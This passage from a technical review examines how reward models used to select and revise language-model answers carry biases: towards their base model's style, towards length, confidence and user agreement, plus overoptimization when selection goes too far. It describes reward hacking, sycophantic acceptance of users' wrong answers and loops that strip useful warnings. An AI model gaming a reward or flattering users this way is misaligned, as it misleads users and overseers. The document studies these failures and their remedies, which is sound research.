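The two larger Skywork models can be compared in the same way as those in the invented table, because they share a training procedure but have different base models. The Llama-based model has a correlation of 0.19 with Llama 3.1's style and 0.08 with Qwen3-8B's. For the Qwen-based model, the correlations are 0.17 and 0.06. The correlation with Llama 3.1's style is 0.11 higher in both cases, so this comparison shows no preference for the base model's style. Each correlation has a margin of error of 0.02 to 0.03, so the comparison could have missed a small preference.

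This doesn't necessarily contradict Malik and colleagues. They compared answers according to which model had written them, while Fein and colleagues measured how typical an answer was of a model, regardless of its source. A slight preference could appear in one test and not the other.

Training seems to affect these preferences more than the base model does. The two larger Skywork models have very similar correlations across the ten styles, and their two sets correlate at 0.92. The Llama-based reward models from Skywork and the Allen Institute share a base model but were trained differently, and their two sets correlate at only 0.54. This evidence is weak because it compares one pair of each kind over ten styles.

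Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models pick up the styles of the models that wrote or labelled their preference data. The DeBERTa reward model dates from 2023 and Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, so this can't explain why the DeBERTa model favours Qwen2.5's style. Text typical of Qwen2.5-7B may have some feature that all five reward models score highly, and that feature could be quality. The measure doesn't control for how good the answers are, so the correlations may include justified preferences.

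### What preference training leaves in place

Reward models also inherit preferences from their base models that are unrelated to whether an answer is correct. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score hundreds of words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers call words about relationships, such as "Love", communion words, and words about individual achievement, such as "Freedom", agency words. On average, the top ten words for Gemma-based reward models included five communion words and no agency words, while the top ten for Llama-based reward models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

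The same difference appears in the probabilities that the base models assign to these words, even before their developers trained them to follow instructions. To compare the base models more directly, Christian and colleagues treated the difference between them as a reward model. When training with a reward r keeps a model close to its starting point, the ideal result is

π₂(y|x) = π₁(y|x) · exp(βr(x, y)) / Z(x).

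Here π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities of answer y to prompt x before and after training, β sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = [log π₂(y|x) − log π₁(y|x)] / β + c(x),

where c(x) depends only on the prompt. Any two language models therefore define a reward that would turn the first into the second, and this reward is highest for answers that the second is much more likely to give.

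A plain difference in logarithms can be huge for words that neither model would ever use. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities, p for the first model and q for the second:

score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p).

If Gemma gives "Love" a probability of 0.6 and Llama gives it 0.1, the word's score is 0.35 × log(0.1/0.6), or about −0.63. Another word with probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.0001 has the same ratio, but a score of only about −0.0006.

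In the comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest out of 85,517 words and word fragments. "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models of different sizes.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from these two base models, using the same data and settings. The gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, then stayed about the same. It remained after training on about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork. With a second dataset, it took about 100,000 pairs to close most of the gap. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion words even more than the Gemma-based one, and 100,000 pairs did not close its gap with Llama.

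Two published reward models still showed a large gap between Llama and Gemma after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training deliberately preserved the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its preferences.

The study suggests how reward models could come to favour their base model's longer answers, because the words a base model is likely to use can keep an advantage after preference training, but it doesn't test whether they do. It is unclear whether 100,000 pairs would be enough to remove other inherited preferences. One dataset that Malik and colleagues used had about 270,000 pairs, and reward models trained on it still ranked their base models' answers higher.

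### Ties through training data

Malik and colleagues found that training data also affects which models' answers a reward model favours. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on Skywork's data did, regardless of their base model.

The reward models could come to favour Tulu in two ways. Tulu's preference data includes answers written by an early version of Tulu, so the reward models may have learned to favour its style. The Allen Institute also trained a later version of Tulu on this data, and that version may have learned to write the kind of answers the labels rate highly. GPT-4o supplied the labels, so the reward models and the later Tulu may both have learned its preferences.

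Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, show how a reward model can pick up a generator's habit from training data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer prompts containing "can you" with good answers that kept mentioning "AI" about half the time, and with poor answers that didn't mention it the rest of the time. The model then answered 5,120 prompts four times each, and GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model on pairs made up of the best and worst answers to each prompt.

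In 41.2% of the pairs, only the better answer mentioned "AI", while in 0.1% only the worse answer did. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. But its rankings didn't indicate why an answer was better, so the reward model learned to give higher scores for the word as well as for quality. On new pairs with similar content, it scored the answer that mentioned "AI" higher 76.9% of the time.

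Using a different judge to label the data would hardly have helped. When GPT-4.1 ranked an answer that mentioned "AI" first and one that didn't last, Gemini 3 Pro gave the same order in 99.8% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 99.4%. In a survey of 20 people, the best answer mentioned "AI" and the worst didn't in 36.1% of cases, while the reverse was true in 1.3%.

Using a different base model doesn't prevent the problem either. Hahm and colleagues trained two more reward models on the same data, one built on Qwen3-4B and the other on Llama 3.2 3B. They used each reward model to train a generator that shared its base model and had no prior link between "AI" and quality. The share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% for the Qwen generator and from 11.0% to 15.0% for the Llama generator. The Llama-based reward model therefore passed on a habit that came from a Qwen generator's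 answers.

Best-of-n selection increased the use of "AI" by about as much as in the main experiment even when only 5% of the training pairs favoured an "AI" answer over a plain one and the rest came from an ordinary preference dataset.

This matters for correction systems that train the reward model on samples from the generator it will judge, as Havrilla and colleagues did. If the generator's good answers tend to share an irrelevant feature, the reward model may learn to reward that feature. An answer key makes the labels more accurate but doesn't prevent this, because it also shows only which answers are right.

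### When unrelated judges make the same choice

The simplest remedy is a reward model unrelated to the generator. Hahm and colleagues tried four (Skywork-Reward, SARM, URM and QRM). All four preferred answers without "AI" when the content was similar, so they didn't share the first reward model's bias.

Yet when they chose the best of up to 16 answers from the altered generator, the share that mentioned "AI" still rose with the number of answers, because the answers that mentioned "AI" were better. When the researchers made the two kinds of answer about equally good, selection by a reward model trained in the same way as the first no longer increased the use of "AI". An outside judge can avoid rewarding a habit for its own sake, but it will still select answers with the habit if the generator never offers a good answer without it.

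Unlike selection, revision could help here by creating the missing option. A critic could tell the generator to keep the content and remove the irrelevant mentions of "AI". A reward model that scored the revised version higher could then select it.

Another remedy is to average the scores of several judges. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If each judge's errors have variance v and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average score of k judges has an error variance of

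v[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

Adding judges shrinks only the second term, so the error variance never falls below ρv. The next table uses the earlier example of a judge choosing the best of four answers. Quality has a standard deviation of 1, each judge's errors have a standard deviation of 2, and the errors are unrelated to quality. A perfect judge would gain 1.03.

| Judges | Correlation between their errors | Error variance | Gain in quality |
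|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 4.0 | 0.46 |
| Four | 0.8 | 3.4 | 0.49 |
| Four | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.55 |
| Four | 0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |

With a correlation of 0.8, three extra judges add almost nothing. At 0.5, even an unlimited number would raise the gain only to 0.59.

Lu and colleagues' results suggest that models from different families can share errors. If the preference for Qwen2.5-7B's style that Fein and colleagues found is partly bias, averaging the five reward models' scores would not remove it, because all five have it. The two larger Skywork models would be an especially poor panel for judging style, even though one is built on Llama and the other on Qwen.

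Shared training data can also make a panel of reward models fail. Hahm and colleagues tested WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models that start from the same model, and trained it on the altered generator's answers. When they used it to train the generator, almost every answer came to mention "AI". Two other methods for making reward models more robust, InfoRM and RRM, limited the share of answers mentioning "AI" to 59% and 67%, but the generator's answers improved much less. The reward models in a useful panel would therefore need different training data as well as different base models.

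It might also be possible to remove a bias from inside a trained reward model. Fein and colleagues do this by finding a direction in the model's internal states that tracks the bias and subtracting it before the model calculates the score. This worked for some simpler biases, but they consider style preferences too complex for it.

Their own results leave some room for doubt. A simple classifier could detect style from the reward models' internal states with an accuracy measure (AUC) of 0.66 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. Removing a single direction lowered the AUC to 0.53 or 0.54 in four of the five models. It fell about as far for several biases they class as simple, so the method may be worth testing on style too.

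### Why training may need a related reward model

Choosing an unrelated reward model can have a drawback if developers also use it to train the generator. Malik and colleagues compared 17 reward models, using each both to choose the best of 16 answers from an early version of Tulu and to guide further training of the same model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method.

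The table leaves out three reward models that the researchers trained on reversed preferences. The last two columns show average scores on different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column. The Tulu model scored 54.1 on the PPO tasks before PPO training.

| Reward models | Number | Score on RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, data includes Tulu's preference pairs | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
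| Built on Tulu, only Skywork's preference pairs | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing answers but the worst at guiding training, where they improved the generator by at most 2.3 points. The Tulu-based models in the first row all improved it by at least 5.4 points, including the one with the lowest benchmark score, 49.8. The gap remained when the researchers changed how strongly PPO kept the generator close to its starting point.

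Training data mattered too. Tulu-based reward models trained only on Skywork's data did worse than the others in PPO, which used prompts from Tulu's data.

These reward models are more closely related than they appear from their labels. Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both started from the pretrained model Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues used only reward models that split text into the same units as the generator, because a mismatch makes PPO harder to set up. They therefore did not test reward models from another family, such as Qwen, in PPO.

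The cause of the training advantage is unclear. Fein and colleagues suggest that preferences for a model's style may explain part of it. Overrating Tulu's text would raise the reward during training, but this alone wouldn't improve the generator's results on the nine benchmark tasks. A style preference would have to help in some other way, perhaps by keeping the generator close to the kind of text that the reward model can score accurately.

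For correction, the best-of-16 results are more relevant, because the generator's weights don't change while it revises an answer. These results give no reason to prefer a related reward model. Across 113 reward models, average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with success at choosing answers, so general accuracy seems to matter much more than the base model. In the table, the Llama-based model with a benchmark score of 69.4 reached 54.7, only slightly more than the 52.4 to 53.8 reached by Tulu-based models with benchmark scores of about 68. A developer could therefore train a generator with a related reward model and use a different, more accurate one to judge its corrections.

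However, all 16 answers to each prompt came from the same generator, so a constant preference for its text would have cancelled out. The experiment also involved no revision. To measure how belonging to the same family affects correction, researchers could take generators from two families and build a reward model on each, using the same preference data. They could then run all four pairings of generator and reward model through the same correction loop, on problems with an answer key that only the researchers see.

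The most useful figure would be the share of wrong drafts that each reward model approves. Suppose the Llama-based reward model approves 30% of Llama's wrong drafts and 25% of Qwen's, while the Qwen-based one approves 24% of Llama's and 29% of Qwen's. The family effect would be (30 − 25) − (24 − 29) = 10 percentage points, or an average of 5 points per reward model. Researchers could use the same runs to measure how many of those extra approvals led to a wrong final answer, and to test whether a more accurate judge from the generator's own family would still do better than a less accurate one from another family.

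## Other reward model errors and what repeated selection does to them

A reward model with no ties to the generator can still make revisions worse, because features such as length or a confident tone can raise an answer's score without improving the answer.

### Length, doubt and agreement

Fein and colleagues also tested for simpler biases in the five reward models from their study of writing styles. One is OpenAssistant's 2023 DeBERTa model, and the other four are recent models that score well on RewardBench 2.

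The length test used GSM8K problems. Each reward model compared a wrong answer (184 words on average) with a right answer of similar length, and also with a padded version of the right answer (477 words on average). An unbiased judge would pick the right answer equally often in both comparisons. DeBERTa did no better than chance when the right answer was unpadded but usually chose it when it was padded, so it was probably responding to length. Several newer models instead chose the wrong answer more often when the right one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

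A loop with DeBERTa as the judge would therefore make answers longer. A loop with one of the newer models would make them shorter, and might keep a short wrong draft over a longer, correct revision.

The researchers tested for bias against doubt by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. The reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer began this way. All five models also preferred a plainly stated wrong answer to the same wrong answer with the hedge, although the hedge would have warned the reader. A correction loop would tend to delete such warnings. It could also flag a correct but cautious draft for revision, and these false alarms are especially harmful when the generator is usually right.

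The third test added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. It included only questions on which the reward model had picked the right answer without a suggestion, so ideally the model would never follow a wrong suggestion and always follow a right one.

| Reward model | Follows a wrong suggestion (%) | Follows a right suggestion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |
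| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |

DeBERTa favored the user's suggested answer about 60% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. The Skywork models sometimes switched away from the right answer even when the user had suggested it, so some of their errors may come from the change in the prompt rather than a bias toward the user's suggestion.

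Kim and Khashabi found that generators also tend to defer to users. If the generator changes a right answer to match the user's mistake, a reward model with the same tendency may reward the change. This could be one reason sycophancy still increased when Africa and Mani used the Skywork Llama model to choose training answers.

### Lists, jargon and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' choices with people's. A language model rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like a list. It then rewrote each result to remove the added feature, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided which version was better. The four reward models were built on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 and trained on the same Skywork preference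 data.

On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They disagreed on only about 15% of list-formatting pairs. The models chose the list 89.5% of the time, but people usually preferred it too, so a strong preference for a feature isn't necessarily an error.

The models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, whereas several of the newer reward models in the GSM8K test penalised length. The two tests used different reward models and different types of question, so a developer can't assume that a particular reward model will favour length or penalise it.

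Reward models did better than prompted LLM judges on flattery. The reward models chose flattering answers roughly half the time, about as often as people did, while three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose them in about 75–85% of pairs.

Slight imbalances in the training data seem to be part of the cause. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that in 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices on the rewritten pairs, but at −0.12 with people's choices. The reward models therefore seem to have turned weak patterns in the labels into much stronger preferences.

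### How a small preference builds up

Suppose a user asks, "Which planet has the most known moons? I think it's Jupiter." The model drafts the answer, "Saturn, though the count changes as astronomers confirm new moons." The table lists invented revisions that reward models with different biases could score higher than this draft.

| Bias in the reward model | Revision that could win |
|---|---|
| Favours length | The same answer with two paragraphs on how moons form |
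| Penalises length | "Saturn." |
| Penalises doubt | "Saturn has the most moons." |
| Favours agreement | "You're right, it's Jupiter." |
| Favours lists | A bulleted list of every planet and its moons |
| Favours jargon | "Saturn has the largest inventory of confirmed natural satellites." |
| Favours vagueness | "The giant planets all have many moons, and the numbers vary." |

Only the revision that agrees with the user is false, but the vague one no longer answers the question, and several others drop the useful warning that the count may change.

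The generator doesn't need to know about a bias for this to happen. Suppose each revision has a 20% chance of leaving out the warning, and the reward model prefers the version without it for 75% of questions. If the versions are otherwise equal, the share of answers that have lost the warning after k rounds is

0.75 × (1 − 0.8ᵏ).

The warning is missing from the answers to 15% of questions after one round, 50% after five and 67% after ten. It can't come back in those answers, because the reward model would reject any revision that restored it.

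### When more selection makes answers worse

Repeated selection can also push a reward model beyond the kinds of answer it learned to judge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They labelled pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then used the smaller models to select answers and the gold model to measure whether the selected answers were better.

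The scores from the smaller models kept rising with more selection, but the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed

R(d) = d(a − b·d).

R is the gain in the gold score over an unselected answer, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the generator would normally write. For best-of-n, the divergence is

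d² = log n − (n − 1)/n,

using the natural logarithm. The coefficient a determines how quickly quality rises at first, and b how strongly the curve bends down. The researchers chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with n up to 60,000.

To find the turning point, we set the slope of R, which is a − 2b·d, to zero. This gives

d\* = a/(2b)

and a maximum gain of a²/(4b). The gain is back to zero at d = a/b, twice the distance to the peak. The next table uses invented coefficients, with a = 1 for both reward models, b = 0.25 for the more robust one and b = 0.40 for the other. Gains are in standard deviations of the gold score.

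| Number of answers, n | d | Gain with b = 0.25 | Gain with b = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | −0.84 |

The gain from selection peaks at d\* = 2, or about 147 answers, with the more robust reward model, and at d\* = 1.25, or about 12 answers, with the less robust one. At 1,000 answers, the less robust model has lost almost all of its gain. Even with the more robust model, choosing from 60,000 answers is hardly more useful than choosing from four.

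The earlier selection formula, which assumed normally distributed errors, can't produce this fall. Gao and colleagues think it happens mainly because the highest-scoring answers are unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, but beyond the lengths in that data, extra length stops helping while the reward model's score keeps rising. In their experiments, larger reward models and more preference data led to better gold scores.

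Because the gold standard was itself a reward model, the experiment left out any difference between the labels and what people want. The smaller models also all used the same GPT-3 architecture, and the researchers warn that correlations between reward models could make the results less typical of those from real human labels.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They used a Llama-based reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained reward models based on Qwen3, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They also derived an upper limit on the gain:

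gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of answer quality, K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further selection can't raise this limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better answers.

In the experiments, the highest gain from best-of-n closely followed √(log M), though log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. More preference data therefore helps, but with rapidly diminishing returns. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

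The turning point can be hard to predict for a particular reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the decline was stronger when the reward model had less training data or noisier labels. Quality fell from the start in some cases, while in others it fell or stayed flat over a wide range of n before suddenly rising. Testing a few small values of n may therefore not reveal where selection stops helping.

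### From sampling to revision

These curves don't directly show how many rounds of revision are safe, because best-of-n chooses among independent answers, while a revision loop changes an existing answer in response to feedback. Ten revisions guided by a detailed critique could move the text much further than choosing the best of ten independent answers would.

Gao and colleagues similarly found that reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so they advise against using divergence to compare methods. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, also argues that distance from the original behaviour can't by itself show which method is most vulnerable to errors in the score. Vulnerability also depends on which answers the judge overrates and whether the method can reach them.

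The essay experiment by Pan and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5's ratings rose well above the human ones, is closer to a correction loop. Human ratings of depth, detail and style stopped improving after the first revision or fell in later ones. The gap between the judge's ratings and the human ones widened when both the writer and the judge were shown three earlier rounds instead of one.

The gap seems to depend more on whether the writer and judge share a history than on how long that history is. When their histories were unequal, one of them had more to read than when each saw a single round, yet the gap was not significant.

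An ordinary reward model receives only the prompt and the current answer, so it doesn't share the generator's history, which is an advantage over a judge that takes part in the conversation. But its other biases stay the same from round to round, and the revisions can still adapt to them. Pan and colleagues always used the same model as writer and judge, so their experiment doesn't show how quickly revisions would adapt to an outside reward model's biases.

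Researchers could test this directly by running such a loop for ten or more rounds and scoring every version with human raters or an answer key that isn't used in the loop. Comparing the scores with those from best-of-n at the same number of model calls would show whether revision reaches the turning point sooner.

### Removing a bias from the reward model

If a developer knows about a bias, one option is to remove it from the reward model's internal states. Fein and colleagues do this as follows:

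1. Collect pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature, such as a padded and an ordinary version of the same right answer.
2. Average the reward model's final internal states for each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p.
3. For a new answer with internal state h, replace h with h − α(p·h)p, where α sets how much of the feature to remove.
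4. Calculate the score from the changed state.

In two dimensions, let p be (0.6, 0.8) and h be (2, 1). Then p·h is 2, and with α = 1 the new state is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along p. This also removes anything else the state encoded along p.

The method narrowed the gap between padded and ordinary answers and reduced the penalty for expressing doubt. The reward models then tended to prefer direct answers when they could identify the right one and hedged answers when they couldn't. The method also reduced a bias towards options in particular positions in a list, though the reduction was clear in only three of the five models.

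Fein and colleagues also tested the length correction on best-of-64 selection. The average strength of the correlation between score and length among answers to the same GSM8K question fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. On RewardBench 2, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The correction can stop a loop from lengthening or shortening answers for no reason, but it does little to help the reward model recognise errors.

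Removing too much of a reward model's preference for confidence can do harm. Another test measured whether reward models preferred the label "confidence: high" for questions they got right. Removing the preference entirely raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's Qwen 8B model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for its Llama 8B model, probably because the Llama model's preference had contained useful information.

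The method failed for agreement with users because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. A simpler remedy may be to delete the user's suggestion from the prompt before the reward model scores the answer. This would have prevented every error in Fein and colleagues' test, which used only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion. In real conversations, a user's opinion may be harder to separate from information the reward model needs.

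Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, make a more targeted change. They find neurons whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks or words repeated from the prompt, and replace that activity with its typical value. The table compares their method with two corrections for length alone, showing the percentage of RewardBench pairs in which the reward model FsfairX chose the better answer.

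| Method | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter | Gap (points) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 95.14 | 77.93 | 17.21 | 86.68 |
| Fixed penalty for each character | 93.45 | 85.12 | 8.33 | 89.67 |
| Length effect estimated and subtracted | 93.45 | 85.95 | 7.50 | 90.08 |
| Neuron replacement | 95.25 | 78.02 | 17.23 | 86.80 |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method avoids the losses the length corrections cause on the first group of pairs. But it leaves the gap between the two groups unchanged, and both length corrections have higher overall accuracy. The method looked better when the researchers used a smaller reward model, GRM, to label training data for Llama 3 8B. The method raised the trained model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.5% to 41.9%, although the fixed penalty raised it to 44.5%.

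The length corrections can overshoot badly enough to largely reverse the bias. On RM-Bench, subtracting the estimated length effect raised accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% on pairs where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, but lowered it from 88.4% to 59.6% on pairs where the better answer did.

Retraining is another option. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the vaguer, longer or more technical version was labelled as worse, but average disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

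### When one bias replaces another

Successfully correcting one bias in a reward model can make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with Skywork's Llama 8B reward model, subtracting points for length. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens on average, but it also raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither the rise in confidence nor the drop in accuracy.

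Hedges take up words, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models already score answers without them higher. This may explain the higher confidence. The fall in accuracy could also come partly from shorter answers leaving less room to reason. In 2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reported that a length correction didn't reduce over-optimisation in methods that train directly on preferences, and might worsen it.

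A correction for length bias can also look successful because of how researchers measure it. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that estimates and subtracts the effect of length. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled answers to all AlpacaEval prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, all four recent reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three had a stronger length bias than before. The second measurement is the relevant one for a self-correction loop, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

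They also prove that a fixed set of test answers can't always show whether a correction removed a bias or shifted it to another feature, even if the true quality of every answer is known. That depends on which answers the generator produces once the corrected reward model is in use. They recommend testing a corrected reward model by using it to train, or select answers from, at least two different generators, while tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as accuracy. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none was reported with enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

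For a correction loop, this means running the whole loop with the corrected judge and examining the final answers, not just checking whether the judge scores better on a reward model benchmark.

### Ensembles, limits and verifiers

A developer can use an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, without knowing their biases in advance. Aouad and colleagues cite ensembles as one way to reduce over-optimisation. One of the studies they cite, by Eisenstein and colleagues in 2023, concluded that ensembles don't eliminate it. The benefit depends on the models making different errors, as with the panels of related judges discussed earlier.

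Fein and colleagues' results suggest that averaging the reward models' scores could reduce the length bias, because DeBERTa favours padding and several newer models penalise it. But all five models penalise doubt and all five sometimes follow a user's wrong suggestion, so an average would keep both biases.

Another approach is to distrust high scores for unusual answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this idea, called pessimism in reinforcement learning, to best-of-n. On GSM8K, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, while the cautious version kept improving. According to the paper, too much caution would reject answers that are unusual because they are better. This could be a particular problem for correction, since a good revision may differ a lot from what the generator normally writes.

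Limiting the number of rounds is simpler and uses less computing. In the invented best-of-n example, stopping at 12 answers captures 86% of the better reward model's maximum gain and nearly all of the weaker one's. Continuing to 1,000 answers would add a little to the gain with the better model but lose almost all of it with the weaker one. If a developer doesn't know how robust the reward model is, it is therefore safer to stop too early than too late. Pan and colleagues' human ratings and the early gains in Jiang and colleagues' feedback experiments are consistent with this.

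Limiting the number of rounds doesn't remove the bias, however. In the example of the disappearing warning, stopping after two rounds would still leave 27% of answers without the warning.

Where a verifier exists, it should decide whether an answer is correct. Hedging doesn't change whether an answer matches an answer key, and comments don't change whether a program passes its tests. The reward model can then choose among the versions that pass. Its biases will still affect style, but they can't bring back a version that the verifier has rejected.

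A verifier can still be incomplete. A loop that keeps revising a program until it passes five tests may produce one that fails a sixth. Wahi argues that reliable improvement requires evidence of quality that is independent of the score being optimised. For code, developers can hold back some of the tests and run them only on the final version. For essays or advice, where no program can check the result, people would have to rate a sample of the drafts and final answers without knowing which is which.
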